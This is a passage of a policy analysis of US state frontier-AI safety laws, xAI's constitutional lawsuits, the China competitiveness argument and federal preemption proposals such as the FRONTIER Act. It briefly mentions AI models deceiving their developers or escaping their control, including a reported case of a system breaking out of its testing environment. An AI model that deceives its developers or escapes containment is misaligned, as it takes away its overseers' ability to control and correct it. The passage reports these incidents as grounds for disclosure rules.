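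The reporting rules address a different problem, which is that a company may prefer to keep quiet when it discovers that its model has deceived it or escaped its control. Other developers with similar models would then learn nothing from the failure. A mandatory report at least informs state officials. California's whistleblower protections, which New York's act lacks, matter because outsiders often can't tell whether a company's published account is true.

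These benefits are real, but they depend on what companies choose to promise. A developer can comply with the law by writing a weak framework and following it. Perault and Ramaswamy also worry that small developers will neglect routine safety problems while they assess catastrophic ones. That concern is reasonable for a company with few safety staff, but neither act requires small developers to write a framework.

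They count compelled speech as another drawback, citing decisions in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that disclosure rules for social media companies burdened free speech. A federal judge in New York, John Cronan, has since reached a different result on a similar law. In August 2026 he dismissed a challenge by Elon Musk's company X to New York's requirement that social media companies disclose how they monitor hate speech and disinformation, as Stempel (2026) reported in *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X*. Cronan found that the law required "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A safety framework contains more judgment than that phrase suggests, so whether disclosure rules in AI laws burden free speech remains an open question, particularly in California.

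If the frontier laws cost developers $5.7 million in a year, lowering the chance of a $1 billion disaster that year by about 0.6 percentage points would offset that cost, before counting any lives saved. Neither courts nor anyone else has a reliable way to measure whether published frameworks lower the risk that much.

Andreessen Horowitz's own writers have since come close to saying so. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) argues that judges "almost never have the data" to compare the costs and benefits of a state law. The test also does not specify what ratio of costs to benefits is too high. A law that costs $2 for every $1 of benefit might survive, but it is unclear whether one that costs $3 or $4 would.

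They propose that every AI bill come with an estimate of its burdens, evidence of its benefits and an account of the alternatives, followed by reviews every six to twelve months. Companies could report their compliance costs anonymously to the Commerce Department. These sensible ideas would improve state laws whatever the courts decide. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what its new rules would cost businesses.

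If neither side can prove much, though, the state will usually win, because the challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive. Arnold & Porter also describe the test as deferential to states.

### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

xAI filed its suit on April 9, 2026, against the Colorado AI Act of 2024. It argued that the act violated the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. Much of the complaint is about speech: xAI objected that Colorado would force it to change what its chatbot Grok says about contested subjects such as race.

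The extraterritoriality claim depends on the act's definition of a consumer as any Colorado resident, wherever that person is. xAI gave the example of a health care company that uses Grok and has no offices in Colorado. If a Colorado resident visited one of its clinics in another state and Grok influenced a medical decision there, xAI could be liable under Colorado law.

This example is strong because every part of the transaction takes place outside Colorado, but it is also unusual. States would ordinarily regulate a Denver employer using Grok to screen local applicants, and xAI acknowledged that it has customers in Colorado. A court could reject the act's application to the distant clinic and leave the rest in place.

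Under Pike balancing, xAI argued that it would have to alter Grok nationwide, and perhaps retrain it, to satisfy one state. It called the law's benefits speculative because the legislature had made no findings that AI was causing discrimination and because civil rights laws already covered the same decisions. These arguments are harder to apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which don't require a developer to change what its model says.

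The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. In January the attorney general had created an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to the department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The first ground listed for these challenges is unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce. But the department's complaint against Colorado relied only on equal protection and did not mention effects on interstate commerce (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

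That silence may mean only that the department took the easiest route into the lawsuit. The judge's order allowing it to join cited the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gives the federal government a right to intervene in equal protection cases of general public importance. The department did not tell Axios whether the intervention was part of the Task Force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*).

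No court has ruled on any of the constitutional claims, although the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described the case as the Task Force's first win. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved a pause that all the parties had requested. Colorado may not enforce the 2024 act, or the law that replaced it, over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules, and it had not done so by mid-November, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

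Colorado's attorney general must adopt the rules before January 1, 2027, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. If the office meets that date, xAI's deadline will fall by the end of January. The company may need to rewrite its case first, because the replacement law removed the duties on algorithmic discrimination at the center of the complaint. That change makes many of the claims moot, according to a commentary in the National Law Review.

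xAI has also sued over two narrower state laws, with little success so far. A California district court refused to block AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, and xAI's appeal was pending in the Ninth Circuit in late April 2026. That case is closer to SB 53 than the Colorado one, because it also concerns what a state can make an AI developer publish. In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of people, using only the First Amendment. The judge denied an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

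## The argument from competition with China, and the national standard offered instead

In November 2025 Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who lead the super PAC Leading the Future, said that New York's RAISE Act would "slow American progress and open the door for China" to lead the world in AI. Newsio's *Here’s what’s in the RAISE Act* reports that they gave the statement to CNBC after announcing their campaign against Alex Bores. President Trump argued for a single federal standard that month, warning that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race."

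This argument holds only if state laws slow the leading American developers, the delay is long enough to matter, and Chinese developers gain from it.

### Do the laws slow American developers?

Moffatt and Vlasto attacked the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which banned unreasonably risky releases. That ban could have slowed a developer down, because a company that could not predict how a court would judge its model might have spent extra months testing it. Bores said opponents had fought the ban fiercely.

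SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act give a company much less reason to wait. A company must publish its transparency report with the model, so a late report could in principle delay a launch. But it can write and review its safety framework and report incidents while its engineers train the next model. Even the upper end of AEI's estimate for complying with the original New York bill is less than a year and a half of one person's work.

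Many developers also do more than SB 53 requires. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that xAI complies by publishing a cursory framework, while its competitors typically publish much fuller ones. If a company can satisfy the law with a few general pages, the law is probably not what takes up its researchers' time.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 support the same conclusion. In April, with SB 53 in force, the company announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities Bullock calls unprecedented. It then released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The federal government, not California, interrupted that release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from everyone.

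So a developer can release very capable models under SB 53, but nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have moved without the law. Release dates do not show a delay of a week or two, or how many staff a company moved from research to compliance. New York's act has not yet taken effect.

### Would a delay help China?

Trump's warning assumes that the American lead is small. A lead of only three months would shrink by about 8% if paperwork delayed each American release by a week. It would shrink no further, because training would continue during the delay. A law that slowed research by 2% would be worse, because the US would lose about another week every year. Disclosure rules are much more likely to delay releases than to slow research.

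China can also gain directly from American models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers, whom it believed to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its model to carry out a large cyberattack with little human involvement. Releasing American models faster can therefore help China as well as hurt it, and the theft of a model could eliminate the American lead. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect their models from theft, which may help a little to preserve that lead.

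The China argument is stronger against laws that states have yet to pass. Bullock predicts that as AI grows more dangerous, states will enact laws that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026, and sees this as a reason to let states keep their power. The campaign could fairly draw the opposite conclusion, because one large state that banned risky releases, as New York's legislature first tried to do, could delay a model's release nationwide.

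### Europe's code, China's own rules and chip exports

Supporters of the state laws point out that leading developers have already accepted similar duties in Europe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, developers of the most advanced models agree to write a safety framework, assess risks before release and report serious incidents.

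The companies were under some pressure to sign, because the code is a way of showing compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. Their signing therefore doesn't prove that they find such duties harmless. But a company that has done this work for Europe can reuse much of it in California and New York, so the state laws add less to its burden than they would on their own.

China also regulates its AI companies, so American developers are not alone in facing regulation. Since 2023 China has required providers of public generative AI services to keep their output in line with "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. These rules are mainly about controlling content, so they are little evidence of how burdensome a law on catastrophic risk would be.

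Bores argues that export controls, the federal limits on selling advanced chips and other technology abroad, are a better test of who is serious about competing with China. Training AI models directly depends on chips, so restricting them could affect China's progress far more than removing a reporting rule in New York would. But this reply is about the sincerity of the people making the China argument. Someone could favor strict export controls and still think the RAISE Act slows American companies.

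### Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies that SB 53 regulates disagree about it. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Governor Newsom signed it. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code or agreed to testing by the federal government.

OpenAI has since asked California to toughen a state law that it once fought, according to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls the industry's turn to state lawmaking "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws would build up a common standard before Congress acts. OpenAI has also asked for mandatory federal rules.

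Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future, which wants Congress to override state AI laws. Stan argues that these positions are consistent because the company cares most about who writes the rules. Brockman's donations are also personal, and a company can prefer a federal law while accepting state laws until one passes.

OpenAI's request is still awkward for the campaign. A company competing with Chinese developers would be unlikely to ask for a tougher state law if it expected that law to make it fall behind them. It might ask for one to burden smaller rivals, a motive that advocates for Little Tech suspect large companies generally have. But SB 53 would do little to burden startups because of its revenue threshold.

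### Is existing law enough?

Nathan Leamer of Build American AI would leave AI harms to existing law and the courts, even if Congress overrode state AI laws. That is reasonable for many everyday harms. A company that lies about its software can already face a fraud claim, and one that expects to pay for the injuries it causes has a reason to prevent them. Leamer's approach also spares companies from rules written for dangers that may never appear.

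Existing law works less well for the disasters that SB 53 and the RAISE Act address. A single incident could cause more damage than a developer can pay for, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used. Fraud law punishes false statements but doesn't generally require a company to disclose a danger it has found in its own product. Bores compared the problem to tobacco companies, which knew that cigarettes caused cancer, denied it and kept selling them.

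Bores also complained that no law had required Anthropic to disclose the cyberattack it reported in November 2025. The state laws only partly address this complaint. SB 53 probably would not have required the disclosure, because its list of reportable incidents does not cover every crime a customer commits with a model.

Relying on existing law would not give companies one national rule, either. Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so a developer freed from SB 53 could still face 50 different sets of rules on when it must pay for an injury.

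### Attempts to override the states without a new safety law

Critics of preemption say it would replace state protections with nothing. That was largely true of the first major attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that House Republicans put into Trump's tax and spending bill in 2025. Bullock writes that it would have left "essentially nothing" in place of the AI-specific laws it overrode. The Senate removed the moratorium that July.

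*Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill in November. That attempt failed as well, and Trump signed an executive order on December 11 instead. The order created the task force that challenges state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program.

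An executive order can pressure states but cannot repeal their laws. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this objection at each step, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law.

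The White House had meanwhile sent Congress a legislative framework, published on March 20, 2026, that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The framework contained only recommendations, so it did not change any state law.

Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will need support from both parties, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

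### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered such a compromise on June 4, 2026. Their Great American AI Act was a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, while Trahan had favored stronger oversight of AI. She wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to back the draft.

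The draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and created federal duties in their place. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the main duties as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and checks by independent verification organizations. These organizations are outside auditors that would assess how well a developer controls catastrophic risk. Bullock says some of the draft's transparency wording came almost verbatim from SB 53.

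Bullock thinks the federal version would work better than the state laws it copied. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply with a few vague pages. It could also license auditors and write conflict-of-interest rules. Illinois's law lets developers choose and pay their own auditors without giving the state explicit power to make such rules, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by going easy on their clients. The draft also authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would run the system.

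The draft also had weaknesses. It did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. It protected employees who reported a violation of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law.

Most of the opposition was about preemption. The draft overrode any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", and it defined development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Some commentators read this as covering only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock doubts that a court would agree. Judges have often looked at what a state law does, whatever its wording, to stop states from drafting around preemption. Under that approach, a rule about how people use AI could be preempted if companies could obey it only by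 changing how they train their models.

Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly have displaced Colorado's SB 26-189, California's rules on automated decisions and its law on disclosing training data, and a Texas law that bars developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. The draft might also have displaced state laws that protect children from harmful chatbots, and it contained no child safety rules to replace them.

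More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states and both parties urged Congress to reject this part of the draft. They wrote that it would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*). MacKenzie's organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had campaigned against the draft's preemption clause. The lawmakers were wrong about catastrophic risk, for which the draft had a stronger framework than any state had, but right about discrimination, privacy and copyright, where states would have lost power over how companies develop AI without getting comparable federal rules in return.

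Bullock thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, but wanted Congress to fix it, mainly by limiting preemption to subjects on which the bill created federal duties. Bullock thought the June order against Fable 5 made a fix more urgent, because the government had improvised a way to block a model using powers designed for other purposes, with no due process for Anthropic.

The draft also had opponents on the other side. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers expected opposition from parts of the industry and members of Congress to stop the draft before a House vote.

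### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. This is close to the fix that Bullock proposed.

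The federal duties are heavier than California's.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework required from | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Minimum standards for the framework | Developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards | Commerce Department sets minimum requirements |
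| Outside checks | No audit required | Annual audit; continuing assessment for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending |
| Power to stop a model | None | Commerce Department may suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for violating an emergency order |

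If SB 53 slows American developers enough to help China, a federal law with audits, minimum standards and the power to halt a model should slow them more. The China argument therefore counts against strict regulation by any government, and gives little reason to prefer Congress to the states. The campaign could reply that one strict rule burdens developers less than several lenient ones. That may be true of paperwork, but a 90-day suspension would delay a model far longer than filing reports in three states.

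The bill's sponsors think oversight and competitiveness are compatible. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan said the bill would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, pointed to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and said such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors". Leamer's approach would leave disclosure of such incidents to the company.

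The FRONTIER Act would also do little for the small companies in the campaign's case. It overrides laws that barely affect them, while most of the laws that do affect them would remain in force. The hiring startup, for example, would save nothing. The June draft would have helped it more because it was broader, but that breadth also provoked most of the opposition.

Build American AI has been vague about the national standard it wants. It could mean the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits and emergency orders, or only the preemption of state laws. Frontier developers would have very different obligations under each.

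The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By the end of November, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January. Broadband Breakfast reported that on November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal act and override weaker ones. Companies would then have to meet both the federal standard and any stricter state laws, so a bill first meant to replace differing state rules could add to them.
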